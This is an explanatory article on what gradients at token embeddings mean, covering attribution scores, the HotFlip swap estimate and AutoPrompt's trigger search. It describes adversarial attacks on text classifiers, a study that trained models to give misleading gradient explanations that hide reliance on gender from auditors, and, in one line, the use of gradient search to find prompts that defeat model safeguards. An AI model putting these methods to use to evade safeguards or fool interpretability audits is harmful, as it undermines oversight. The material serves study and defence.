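# What gradients at token embeddings mean when text cannot vary continuously

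## How text becomes numbers, and where the gradient is taken

A language model is a neural network that computes numbers from text, such as the probability of each possible next word or the probability that a film review is favourable. It represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, or list of real numbers, called an embedding. The model computes its result from these vectors using arithmetic that has derivatives. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can therefore calculate how fast a chosen result would change if one of the input vectors changed slightly. The gradient at a token embedding is that rate of change for the vector representing one token.

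Researchers use these gradients mostly to find the words a prediction depended on, which helps explain it, and to search for replacement words that would change the prediction. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys both uses. Both face the same difficulty, because a word cannot change by a small amount. A writer can replace "good" with "fine" or delete it, but cannot move it part of the way towards "fine".

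### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, word pieces or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Developers typically train the tokenizer before the model and then keep it fixed. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule of thumb for English, about four characters or three quarters of a word per token, and puts common vocabulary sizes between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand tokens.

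Each token has an integer id, its place in the vocabulary. Token 501 is no closer in meaning to token 500 than to token 90,000, so a network cannot usefully calculate with the ids themselves. Instead, it uses each id to look up a row of numbers in the embedding matrix, a table with one row for every token. That row is the token's embedding. Training adjusts the entries of this table along with all the other weights. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers for Llama 3 70B and about 262,000 rows of 5,376 numbers for Gemma 3 27B, which makes over a billion entries in each table.

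There are two ways to describe how a token gets its row. The plain one is a lookup: take the id, go to that row, copy it out. The other uses a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and holds a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix gives the same row. Take a vocabulary of three tokens with two numbers each:

| Token | Embedding |
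|---|---|
| 1 | (0.2, 1.0) |
| 2 | (0.7, −0.3) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.4) |

The one-hot vector of token 2 is (0, 1, 0). Its product with the embedding matrix is 0 × (0.2, 1.0) + 1 × (0.7, −0.3) + 0 × (−0.5, 0.4) = (0.7, −0.3), which is the second row. Software normally looks up the row directly, since multiplying a hundred thousand rows by zero is wasted work.

The multiplication matters for calculus because the product has a derivative with respect to the token, while the lookup does not. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) point this out in *ADAPT*, which describes a method that searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of a model. An id cannot go from 2 to 2.01, because the table has no row 2.01. But the vector (0, 1, 0) can go to (0.01, 1, 0), and the product then moves slightly, to (0.702, −0.29), even though no token has that embedding.

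### A function with more inputs than there are texts

A text of n tokens enters the network as a grid of numbers with n rows and d columns, where d is the length of an embedding. Most current language models are transformers, which pass this grid through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step lets every position use information from other positions, and a second step transforms each position separately. The models also encode word order, some by adding a vector to each embedding. The grid keeps its shape until the last step, which turns the vector at a position into one score, called a logit, per vocabulary entry. Logits can be any real numbers, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. A classifier ends the same way, but with one logit per class.

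All of these operations accept arbitrary real numbers, so the network is a function on all n × d grids of real numbers. Very few of these grids correspond to texts. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^n texts of n tokens, or roughly 10^51 for ten tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000. These texts are finitely many points in a space of 81,920 dimensions, so each has a neighbourhood that contains no other text.

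A language model can be evaluated at vectors that are not the embedding of any token. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) tested pretrained models from the Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families on vectors that lie between the embeddings of two tokens. It reports that the models treated such a vector as meaningful and distinct from both tokens, although such inputs were very rare in training. Inputs that no text can supply also have a practical use. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts hard prompts, which are ordinary token sequences, with soft prompts, which are vectors that engineers optimise directly and that need not correspond to any words. Neither example settles whether a model's behaviour at these vectors predicts its behaviour on the nearest texts.

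### The gradient at an embedding, and how a computer gets it

A gradient, as the term is used here, is taken of a single number, but a language model outputs V numbers at every position, so whoever takes the gradient has to choose a single number to differentiate. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) name logits and probabilities as the common choices for explaining a prediction. Methods that search for damaging word changes often use the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. For a single prediction, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer.

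These choices give different gradients. The probability of one token depends on the logits of all V tokens, because the probabilities sum to 1, so its gradient combines the gradients of all V logits. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of p multiplied by −1/p, so it points the opposite way and has a different length.

Let F be the chosen number and x the embedding at one position. The embedding gradient g is a vector of d derivatives, one for each coordinate of x. Its k-th entry is the rate at which F changes as the k-th coordinate of x increases, with the other coordinates, the other tokens and the weights held fixed. If x changes by a very small vector δ, F changes by approximately the dot product g · δ, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. The gradient depends on the whole text, so it generally differs between two occurrences of the same word in a sentence, even though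 their embeddings are the same.

Computing g takes two passes through the network. The forward pass computes the output from the embeddings as usual and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule step by step until it reaches the embeddings. *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the technique with a function small enough to work through by hand, ln(a) + ab − sin(b), at a = 2 and b = 5.

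- Forward: ln 2 is 0.693, the product is 10, sin 5 is −0.959, and the result is 11.652.
- Backward, first step: the result changes at rate +1 with the logarithm, +1 with the product and −1 with the sine.
- Backward, second step: per unit of a, the logarithm changes by 1/2 and the product by 5, so the rate for a is 5.5. Per unit of b, the product changes by 2 and the sine by cos 5, which is 0.284 and counts negatively, so the rate for b is 1.716.

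A single backward pass has produced the rates for both inputs. In a transformer the chain is far longer, but the procedure is the same. Developers use it during training to compute the rates for the weights, and then change the weights. Baydin and colleagues note that the same pass can also compute the gradient at the inputs. To study a finished model, one keeps the weights fixed and uses only the input gradient.

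According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), computing the gradient of one output number takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the number itself, however many inputs there are. Estimating the gradient by nudging one coordinate at a time and rerunning the model would take 81,920 extra runs for ten tokens in Llama 3 70B.

### From the embedding gradient to the one-hot gradient

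The backward pass can go one step further, through the embedding matrix to the one-hot vector. Call the one-hot vector h, with entries h_v for each token v in the vocabulary, and let E_v be the row of the embedding matrix that belongs to v. The k-th coordinate of the embedding is then

x_k = Σ_v h_v E_vk

and so x_k changes at the rate E_vk when h_v grows. The chain rule multiplies this by the rate at which F changes with x_k and sums over the coordinates:

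∂F/∂h_v = Σ_k g_k E_vk = E_v · g

Entry v of the one-hot gradient is the dot product of token v's embedding and the embedding gradient. Suppose the text contains token 2 from the small vocabulary above, and the embedding gradient at that position is g = (2, −1). The one-hot gradient is then −0.6 for token 1, 1.7 for token 2 and −1.4 for token 3.

The one-hot gradient has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that don't appear in the text, so it is the starting point for estimating the effect of token swaps. But it contains no information about the model's response beyond what is in g. For Llama 3 70B, it has about 128,000 entries at each position, all determined by the 8,192 entries of g and the fixed embedding table.

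The formula also shows which scores are equivalent despite their different names. *Typhoon* (2023), a method for choosing which words to hide from a model during training, scores a token by the one-hot gradient at the token's own entry. *ABLE* (2026), which compares language models by the words their answers depend on, scores a token by the dot product of its embedding and the embedding gradient, known as gradient × input. These are the same quantity, except that the two methods differentiate different outputs. Two other scores sound alike but are different. Ferrando and colleagues describe a score that is the length of the embedding gradient, g. Madsen and colleagues describe taking the gradient at the one-hot vector and reducing it to one number per token, often its length. That length depends on the embedding matrix as well as on g, so the two scores can rank the words of a sentence differently.

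### Good, fine and bad

To make the later arguments easier to check, suppose that a classifier reads reviews of the form "The film was …", where the last word is "good", "fine" or "bad". Only one coordinate of that word's embedding, s, affects the output. The logit for "favourable" is 4s, and its probability is sigmoid(4s), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is equivalent to softmax with two classes when the other class has logit 0.

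| Word | s | Logit 4s | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 4 | 0.982 |
| fine | 0.5 | 2 | 0.881 |
| bad | −1 | −4 | 0.018 |

Here the embedding matrix is a column of three numbers, and the one-hot vector of "good" is (1, 0, 0). The formula gives a probability for every real s, but s takes only three values in reviews.

We can ask three different questions about "good" in this classifier, and they are easy to confuse because the same gradient appears in the answer to each.

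The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in the vector, such as increasing s from 1 to 1.001, and is exact in the limit of ever smaller steps. No review contains the vectors that such a change produces.

Running the model again on edited text shows the effect of a real edit, such as replacing "good" with "bad" or deleting it, and requires no derivative. For deletion, Ferrando and colleagues describe measuring this effect as the probability with the token minus the probability without it. Using the gradient takes less computation than many reruns, but it only approximates their results and can be wrong.

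The classifier gives 0.982 to a four-word sentence, and we want to know how much each word contributed to that score. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measures which input tokens most influenced an output using integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral reference input to the real one. Rerunning the model with words deleted isn't enough to divide the credit between them. In a review that ends in "not bad", deleting either word changes the output, but the two changes may not add up to the effect of the phrase. A credit score therefore needs a rule for dividing the total and a reference input to measure the total from. One such rule, which Madsen and colleagues call completeness, is that the scores must sum to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the reference input. This rule doesn't determine how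 much of the difference to assign to "not" and how much to "bad".

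## What a derivative can mean at an input that cannot move slightly

An embedding gradient describes tiny changes to a vector, and no edit to a text makes a tiny change. It is fair to ask whether the gradient then has anything to do with text. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021), a thesis on how to explain the outputs of text classifiers, argues that explanations built on gradients have no theoretical justification for language. With the last step made explicit, the reasoning goes like this:

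1. Every input is a sequence of tokens, so it is one of finitely many points, each with empty space around it.
2. Training and testing constrain the model's output only at those points.
3. The gradient at a point depends on the output at nearby points, and none of those is a text.
4. So two models can agree on every text and still have different gradients.

The thesis contrasts text with photographs. If someone brightens a photograph very slightly, the result is still a photograph, so nearby points are also inputs the model could receive.

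### Same answers, different slopes

To prove this conclusion, we can take the classifier for "The film was …", whose logit is 4s, and add the term −8(s − 1)(s − 0.5)(s + 1). This term is zero at s = 1, 0.5 and −1, the values for "good", "fine" and "bad", so the logits for those words stay the same. Its slope is nonzero at all three values, so the derivatives change.

| Word | s | Logit in both classifiers | Slope of the original | Slope after the addition |
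|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 1 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| fine | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| bad | −1 | −4 | 4 | −20 |

For any given review, the two classifiers output the same probability. But at "good", a small increase in s raises the original classifier's logit and lowers the other's.

The same trick works for any network and any vocabulary in which no two tokens share an embedding. Let r be smaller than the distance between any two embeddings. Let φ be a smooth function of distance that equals 1 very close to zero and equals 0 beyond r. Choose any vector a_v for each token v and define

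B(x) = Σ_v φ(|x − E_v|) a_v · (x − E_v)

B is zero at the embedding of token v, because x − E_v is zero in the term for v and φ is zero in all the other terms. Very close to that embedding, B(x) is a_v · (x − E_v), which has gradient a_v. If F is the original network, F + B has the same output on every text, but its gradient at E_v is g + a_v instead of g. We can choose any a_v, so we can give the new gradient any value. Whole texts are also isolated points, so the same construction can give each text its own arbitrary gradient.

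Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a related theorem for data on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. The model's outputs on the data determine its slopes along the surface but not its slopes perpendicular to it.

Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income, and then adds 1000 × (0.4 × income − tax) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes, but the gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for tax, which makes gender look negligible. Texts are a more extreme case because they are isolated points in embedding space, with no surface to move along, so a model's outputs on them determine no part of the gradient.

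### A network built to mislead

The proof shows that such a function exists, but not that one would arise in practice. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues built one deliberately in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020). They started with classifiers based on BERT, then a standard transformer for text classification. They trained a second, smaller transformer to give all classes the same probability for any text, while concentrating its gradient × input scores on chosen tokens, such as the first token or common words like "the" and "of".

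Then they added the outputs of the two models. The small model contributed about the same amount to every class, so it rarely changed the prediction. The merged and original models made the same predictions on 99% of the sentiment examples, and on 98% of the examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the small model's gradient was much larger than the original model's. In the original sentiment model, the first token had the highest gradient × input score in 8.3% of examples. After the merger, it did in 99.5%.

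The manipulation also affected HotFlip, a method that chooses token swaps from gradients. Wang and colleagues counted how many swaps HotFlip took to change the model's answer. In the original sentiment model, one swap was enough in 31.7% of cases. In the model with the inflated first token, a similar share, 31.4%, needed two swaps, because HotFlip typically replaced the first token before anything else. This effect was modest, but when the small model inflated the scores of common words instead, HotFlip replaced those words first, and Wang and colleagues judged it nearly useless for finding the words that mattered.

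This is a serious problem for an auditor who receives a model from someone with something to hide. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell surgeons' biographies from physicians', using data that encouraged it to rely on gender. The merger cut the average score of gender pronouns from 0.017 to 0.006 but barely changed the model's accuracy.

It is weaker evidence about models that nobody has tampered with. When Wang and colleagues tried training the misleading gradients directly into a single language model, its accuracy dropped noticeably in preliminary experiments. Changing a model's gradients without changing its answers may therefore be harder in practice than the proof suggests, though a better training recipe might have succeeded, as one did for images. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes image classifiers trained with an extra term that pushed the input gradient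 towards an arbitrary patch in the top left corner. Their accuracy stayed the same, but gradient-based explanations became much worse.

### What ordinary training does near a token

Ordinary training has no such extra term, and the loss doesn't reward a model for adding B. There are also reasons to think that training constrains the function between tokens.

Token embeddings move during training. After each batch of text that contains "good", the optimiser uses the gradient of the loss to move the vector for "good" by a small step. The vector has therefore occupied many nearby points, and the network had to predict text from each of them. These steps reduce the loss only if the slope at the old point roughly predicts the loss at the new one, so gradient descent could not learn embeddings if the slopes were arbitrary.

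That reply supports the gradient only over the length of a training step, which is usually much shorter than the distance to another word's embedding. The row also passes through very little of a space with thousands of dimensions, and the rest of the network changes during training too. At a point the row left long ago, the finished model may give quite a different output from the one it gave when the row was there.

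Soft prompts provide less direct evidence. They suggest that a frozen network can do a lot with input vectors that are not words. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models in which the second was a copy of the first that had received further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. They froze the first model and trained only 256 input vectors, using correct responses from the second. In 22 of 23 settings across mathematics, coding and multi-step computer tasks, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the improvement. For one mathematics model, they closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' output probabilities, whereas written instructions with the same intent closed at most 2.1%.

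But the network can behave very differently at a soft prompt than at the nearest words. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that replacing each learned vector with its closest token produces gibberish and loses the entire gain. The vectors' positions still carry some meaning. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), the five tokens nearest to a learned vector formed tight clusters of related meaning, which did not happen for random vectors. However, *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites a finding by Bailey and colleagues that soft prompts lie outside the distribution of token embeddings. An optimiser searches for vectors that work, so its success shows that useful points exist, but not that the slope at "good" predicts the output at "fine".

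A more direct test is to move gradually from one word's embedding to another's and observe the output. Marro and colleagues did this between "apples" and "bananas" in Llama 3. When they asked whether the fruit was red, the answer changed smoothly from yes to no. When they asked for its most common colour, the model answered "green" for part of the way, which was not its answer at either end. So the function between these two words was smooth but not linear.

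None of this refutes the logic of the sceptical argument, but it does change what follows from it. The thesis concedes that local behaviour can indicate global behaviour when a function is well regularised, meaning that training has kept it from varying wildly, and asks researchers to check this before they rely on gradients. Madsen and colleagues similarly note that the gradient is clearly a valid explanation for a linear model, but that this is not guaranteed for other models. Whether gradients predict the effects of token swaps in a particular model therefore has to be tested by experiment, because no proof about all possible functions can settle it.

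### Directions that the data never enters

Ordinary training can leave noise in a gradient. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed a small network in which each first-layer unit takes the dot product of its weights with the input. Each training update adds multiples of the inputs to those weights. If all the inputs lie in a plane through the origin, every update also lies in that plane, so the part of the weights perpendicular to the plane keeps its random starting value.

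That leftover part appears in the gradient. For an input in a space of d dimensions, of which ℓ are perpendicular to the data, and a network with m units, of which k are active, the perpendicular part of the gradient has length at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with a probability that approaches 1 as ℓ grows. If half the units are active and half the dimensions are perpendicular, this is about 0.35. Melamed and colleagues show that starting with smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, can make the network less sensitive in these directions.

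For example, each position in a DNA sequence holds one of four letters, A, C, G or T, and many networks read the sequence directly as one-hot vectors, with no embedding matrix. The four entries of a one-hot vector always sum to 1, so the data lies on a flat three-dimensional surface, called a simplex, inside a four-dimensional space. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) point out in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* that training gives the network no information about what should happen off this surface. They conjecture that the part of the gradient perpendicular to the surface is mostly noise.

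The perpendicular direction is (1, 1, 1, 1), because the sum of the entries changes fastest that way. Removing that part of a gradient means subtracting the mean of its four entries from each entry. To see why this is harmless, suppose the network contains an extra term c × (sum of the entries − 1). The term is zero for every DNA sequence but adds c to all four entries of the gradient, and subtracting the mean removes c.

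Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on synthetic 200-letter sequences in which they had planted known patterns. They trained several networks 50 times each, from different random starting weights, and compared the gradient scores with the locations of the patterns. The correction consistently improved the match on several measures of similarity. It also improved integrated gradients and two other methods that average gradients.

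Most gradients lay fairly close to the surface, and Majdandzic and colleagues describe the learned functions as largely aligned with it. Still, about 5–15% of positions had a gradient at more than 60° to the surface, and 20–40% had one at more than 30°. Larger random starting weights increased this noise, as one would expect from the analysis by Melamed and colleagues. The correction removes only this source of noise, and its effect on individual sequences can be slight.

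### From four letters to a hundred thousand tokens

For text too, the entries of a one-hot gradient are meaningful only as differences between tokens. In the three-token vocabulary from the previous section, the one-hot gradient was (−0.6, 1.7, −1.4). Subtracting its mean, −0.1, gives the corrected version, (−0.5, 1.8, −1.3). The entry for token 3 minus the entry for token 2 is −3.1 in both. A swap removes one token and inserts another, so adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change the difference.

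A single entry of the one-hot gradient can change even when the model's outputs do not. Suppose a developer adds the vector (1, 0) to every embedding and has the network subtract it before doing anything else. The model gives the same output on every text, and the embedding gradient is still (2, −1), but every entry of the one-hot gradient rises by 2, to (1.4, 3.7, 0.6). The differences between entries stay the same. Gradient × input is one of these entries, so its value depends on the arbitrary choice of origin for the embedding space.

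The geometry of token embeddings is less like that of DNA. Large language models have many more tokens than embedding dimensions, so the differences between embeddings usually span the whole space, and no vector except zero is perpendicular to all of them. Every part of the embedding gradient is then relevant to some swap, and a correction like the one for DNA would have nothing to remove. Embeddings may still vary much less in some directions than in others, in which case training has constrained the function less in those directions.

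The remaining problem is the distance each swap covers. Combining small fractions of a thousand different token swaps can produce any tiny step in the embedding vector, but a writer can make only whole swaps, and each one moves the vector all the way to another token's embedding.

An informal experiment with ModernBERT-large, a December 2024 model that fills in blanks in text, illustrates these distances. The prompt was "The animal that says bark is a ____", and the target was the model's output for the same prompt with "neigh" in place of "bark". With the weights frozen, an optimiser repeatedly adjusted the prompt's embeddings, using the gradient to reduce the mismatch. The output soon matched the target, but after 500 steps the vector for "bark" had moved only about 0.8, while "neigh" was about 2.5 away. The closest token was still "bark", even after 10,000 steps.

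The vector had moved towards "neigh" more than towards any other token, but the cosine between its movement and the direction of "neigh" was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean it had moved directly towards "neigh". Even this much agreement was unusual across 64 prompts. When the experimenter started from random vectors instead, the output again reached the target before any vector's nearest token changed. In a later run with Llama-3.2-1B, the nearest tokens of random starting vectors did change, but the new ones made no sense as text.

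The gradient was useful for changing the output but a poor guide to which word would change it. Small shifts spread over the prompt could make the model output "horse", though none of them amounted to a different word. Because all the vectors moved together, the experiment doesn't test whether the gradient at one position predicts the effect of a single word swap.

### The length of the gradient

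Many methods ignore the gradient's direction and use only its length. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that nobody can move a word in the direction of its gradient. The length is the fastest rate at which the output can rise per unit of distance, but the output rises at that rate only in the gradient's own direction, where there may be no token. In the small vocabulary, the gradient (2, −1) at token 2 has length 2.24, so the output can rise steeply from there. But the differences in the one-hot gradient are −2.3 for a swap to token 1 and −3.1 for a swap to token 3, so both available swaps are estimated to lower the output. A long gradient therefore shows that the model is sensitive to the input vector at that position, but not necessarily that changing the word there would matter. The choice of score matters too. *Attention Meets Post-hoc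 Interpretability* (2024) warns that the length, gradient × input and other common scores can give contradictory explanations.

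## Estimating the effect of a token swap from one backward pass

We can use the gradient at a token's embedding to estimate how much replacing that token with a specific other token would change the output. The gradient's length alone is not enough, because it doesn't depend on the replacement. A single backward pass lets us estimate the effect of every possible swap in the text.

### The swap formula

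Suppose we want to know how the output would change if we replaced token a with token b at one position in a text. The swap changes entry a of that position's one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and entry b from 0 to 1, so the change in the input is a vector with −1 at a, +1 at b and 0 everywhere else.

When an input changes by a very small vector, the output changes by approximately the dot product of that vector and the gradient. A swap is not a small change, but we can still put it into the same formula. Doing so assumes local linearity, meaning that the output keeps changing at its initial rate all the way from a to b. Only two terms of the dot product are nonzero, which leaves

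predicted change = ∂F/∂h_b − ∂F/∂h_a

Each entry of the one-hot gradient is a token's embedding dotted with the embedding gradient g, so an equal form is

predicted change = E_b · g − E_a · g = (E_b − E_a) · g

Here E_b − E_a is the move from the old embedding to the new one, and g is the gradient at the old embedding. The estimate is called first-order because it uses only first derivatives. In the small vocabulary from earlier, the move from token 2 to token 3 is (−0.5, 0.4) − (0.7, −0.3) = (−1.2, 0.7). Its dot product with g = (2, −1) is −3.1, which matches the difference between the two tokens' entries in the one-hot gradient.

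Any constant shared by all the entries cancels in this subtraction. E_a · g is the same for every replacement at a given position, so sorting those replacements by E_b · g alone gives the same order. This shortcut fails between positions because E_a · g can differ. Suppose the current token scores 4.5 and the best replacement scores 5 at one position, while at another the current token scores −1 and the best replacement scores 2. The predicted effect is 0.5 for the first swap and 3 for the second, although the second replacement has the lower score.

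In the film classifier, the logit for "favourable" is 4s, so its slope is 4. The embeddings of "good", "fine" and "bad" are 1, 0.5 and −1, which makes the one-hot gradient (4, 2, −4). For a review that ends in "good", the predicted change in the logit is −4 − 4 = −8 if "bad" replaces it and 2 − 4 = −2 if "fine" does. Running the classifier on the edited reviews gives logits of −4 and 2 in place of 4, so the real changes are also −8 and −2. The estimates are exact because this logit is linear in s, but for an ordinary network they are approximations.

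A ten-token text in Llama 3 70B allows about 1.28 million single-token swaps. Measuring the effect of every swap would take a forward pass for each, while estimating them all takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication of the ten gradients by the embedding matrix.

### HotFlip

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate for text as a way to find adversarial examples. These are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The main target was a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into world news, sport, business, and science and technology. The tokens were therefore characters, and a "flip" replaced one with another.

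Here the differentiated number is the loss, J, and HotFlip looks for the flip with the largest predicted rise in it,

max over i and b of (∂J/∂h_ib − ∂J/∂h_ia)

where i is a position, a is the character now at that position and b is a possible replacement. In one example, the classifier assigned an article about the hundredth birthday of the South African township Soweto to world news with 57% confidence. After a single flip turned "mood" into "mooP", it chose science and technology with 95% confidence.

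Many articles need more than one flip. Simply applying the flips with the highest estimates is risky, because the first flip changes the gradient at every other position. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts and extends the most promising ones:

1. Compute the gradient for the original text and keep the best few flips, say ten.
2. Apply each of them separately, and compute a new gradient for each altered text.
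3. Add the estimate for each possible next flip to the total for the flips already made, and keep the ten best totals.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the number of flips reaches a limit.

The score for three flips is the sum of three estimates, each computed from the loss gradient at the text just before that flip. Suppose an article has 200 characters, the alphabet has 70, and the limit is 20 flips. A beam search of width ten needs about 200 forward and 200 backward passes. The same search with exact losses would need about 2.8 million forward passes.

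Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed changes to at most 10% of an article's characters and ruled out any change that produced another word in the vocabulary. The beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even counting only wrong answers given with at least 90% confidence. With a confidence threshold of 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. People could still read the altered articles, and the median accuracy of crowd workers who sorted them fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

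This success shows that the estimates rank flips well enough for an attack, but not that the predicted sizes are right, since the search needs only some damaging flips near the top of the list. The search can also miss damaging combinations. Madsen and colleagues cite the double negative, where the effect depends on two changes together. Recomputing the gradient after the first change helps, but only if that change scores well enough on its own to stay in the beam.

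HotFlip also covers insertions and deletions, which it treats as a series of flips because all the later characters move along by one place.

Replacing a whole word can change the correct answer. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, the classifier should change its answer, so the new review is not an adversarial example. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to a word-level sentiment classifier, they therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also excluded common function words and different forms of the same word. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the test sentences that the model had classified correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" changed the classifier's answer for a negative review.

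Someone explaining a prediction doesn't need such rules. Replacing "good" with "bad" is useful to them because it changes the meaning, and the formula applies in the same way.

### Training on real flips and on altered vectors

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, had already done this for text by altering the embeddings and leaving the words alone. Their change to the embeddings was

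r = −ε g / |g|

where g is the gradient of the log probability of the correct label with respect to all the embeddings in the text, and ε sets the size of the step. This is the direction in which the correct answer loses probability fastest. Miyato and colleagues noted that the altered vectors correspond to no words and that an attacker presumably couldn't supply them. They therefore offered the method as a way to make classifiers generalise better, and explicitly not as a defence.

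The method worked for that purpose, and a variant that also learns from unlabelled text cut the error rate on film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Random changes to the embeddings helped less than any of the gradient-based versions. Miyato and colleagues explain that a random vector in a high-dimensional space is usually almost perpendicular to the gradient, so it barely affects the loss.

Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted this method to characters and compared it with training on HotFlip's flips and on random character changes. They then attacked each classifier with HotFlip's beam search, using flips only.

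| Adversarial training | Error on unaltered articles | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Altered embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip's flips | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on altered embeddings reduced the attack's success by about 11 percentage points, even though none of those embeddings belonged to a character. So the model's behaviour at vectors that match no text is somewhat related to its behaviour on edited text. But training on flips reduced the attack's success by about 29 points, which suggests that the steepest small step in embedding space is a poor substitute for the edits an attacker can make.

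The random changes complicate this reading because they produced real text, yet training on them helped less than training on altered embeddings. Apparently, a useful training example has to be both real text and difficult for the model, and the gradient helps find difficult examples.

The comparison favours HotFlip in one respect, because its classifier was tested on the same kind of edit it had trained on. The size of the changes may also matter, since HotFlip altered 20% of the characters in each training article and no setting of the embedding method is clearly equivalent. The experiment covered only one architecture and one set of news articles. Even the best-defended classifier failed against more than two thirds of the attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the weaker attack they used in training, which applied all its flips after a single backward pass.

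### Shortlist first, then run the model

HotFlip adds up estimates to decide which texts to keep. Many later methods use the estimates only to make a shortlist, then run the model on every text in it.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this procedure to find out what a language model had learned before anyone trained it for a specific task. They gave a model such as BERT a film review, a few extra "trigger" tokens and a blank to fill, and used the word it predicted to classify the review. The search had to find trigger tokens that made the correct class as probable as possible across many reviews. Each round has three steps:

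1. On one batch of reviews, compute the gradient of the log probability of the correct class at one trigger position.
2. Score every vocabulary token by its embedding dotted with that gradient, and keep the top k (10 or 100 in the sentiment experiments).
3. Run the model with each of these k tokens in place on a second batch, and keep the best.

The search ranks tokens for one position at a time, so it can leave out the current token's score. Shin and colleagues say that making the shortlist takes roughly one forward and one backward pass. The check adds k forward passes.

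The best triggers for RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". The model classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly with these triggers, compared with 85.2% with a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand. An automatic method also chose the words that counted as positive or negative answers, so the triggers may not account for the whole difference. A person would probably not have thought of this prompt, but the search found it using real tokens at every step, rather than vectors that match no text.

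The final check runs the model on each shortlisted token, so a token with a high estimate but no real effect wastes only one forward pass. But if a useful token has a low estimate, it never reaches the shortlist, and nothing in the procedure reveals the omission. A longer shortlist reduces this risk but requires more forward passes. Attackers use the same procedure to search for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

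The procedure can also show which tokens matter in a text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for readable prompts that strongly activate a chosen neuron in the language model Pythia-12B. At each position in a prompt, they used the gradient to choose 32 replacement tokens, then recorded the largest and smallest reductions in activation that these caused. If the largest reduction is big, at least one replacement can switch the neuron off. If the smallest is also big, all 32 can, and the neuron depends on that exact token. A neuron in layer 2 depended mostly on tokens near the end of its prompt, while one in layer 17 responded to earlier context.

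These scores are measured effects of swaps, and the gradient was used only to choose which swaps to measure. The smallest reduction among the 32 replacements is an upper limit on the smallest possible reduction, because a replacement outside the 32 might have preserved the activation better.

The same formula also appeared in statistics. *Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) describes a sampler for probability distributions over discrete variables, such as pixels that are either black or white. The sampler changes one variable at a time. It uses the gradient to estimate how each possible change would affect the log probability, and proposes changes with higher estimates more often. It then uses the exact probabilities to accept or reject each proposal, so inaccurate estimates make the sampler slower but don't bias its samples in the long run.

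Grathwohl and colleagues also put a limit on the slowdown. Compared with a sampler that computes every difference exactly, theirs is at least

c = exp(−LD²/2)

times as efficient per step, where D is the length of the longest allowed move and L is a bound on how fast the gradient changes. For one standard model of interacting magnetic spins on a grid, c is 0.67 whatever the size of the grid. They also observe that many continuous functions can describe the same discrete distribution, which is the ambiguity behind the earlier proof about classifiers with equal answers and different slopes. Here the theorem suggests which function to choose, namely the one whose gradient changes most slowly. With a trained language model, the function is already fixed.

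### Averaging gradients from several tokens

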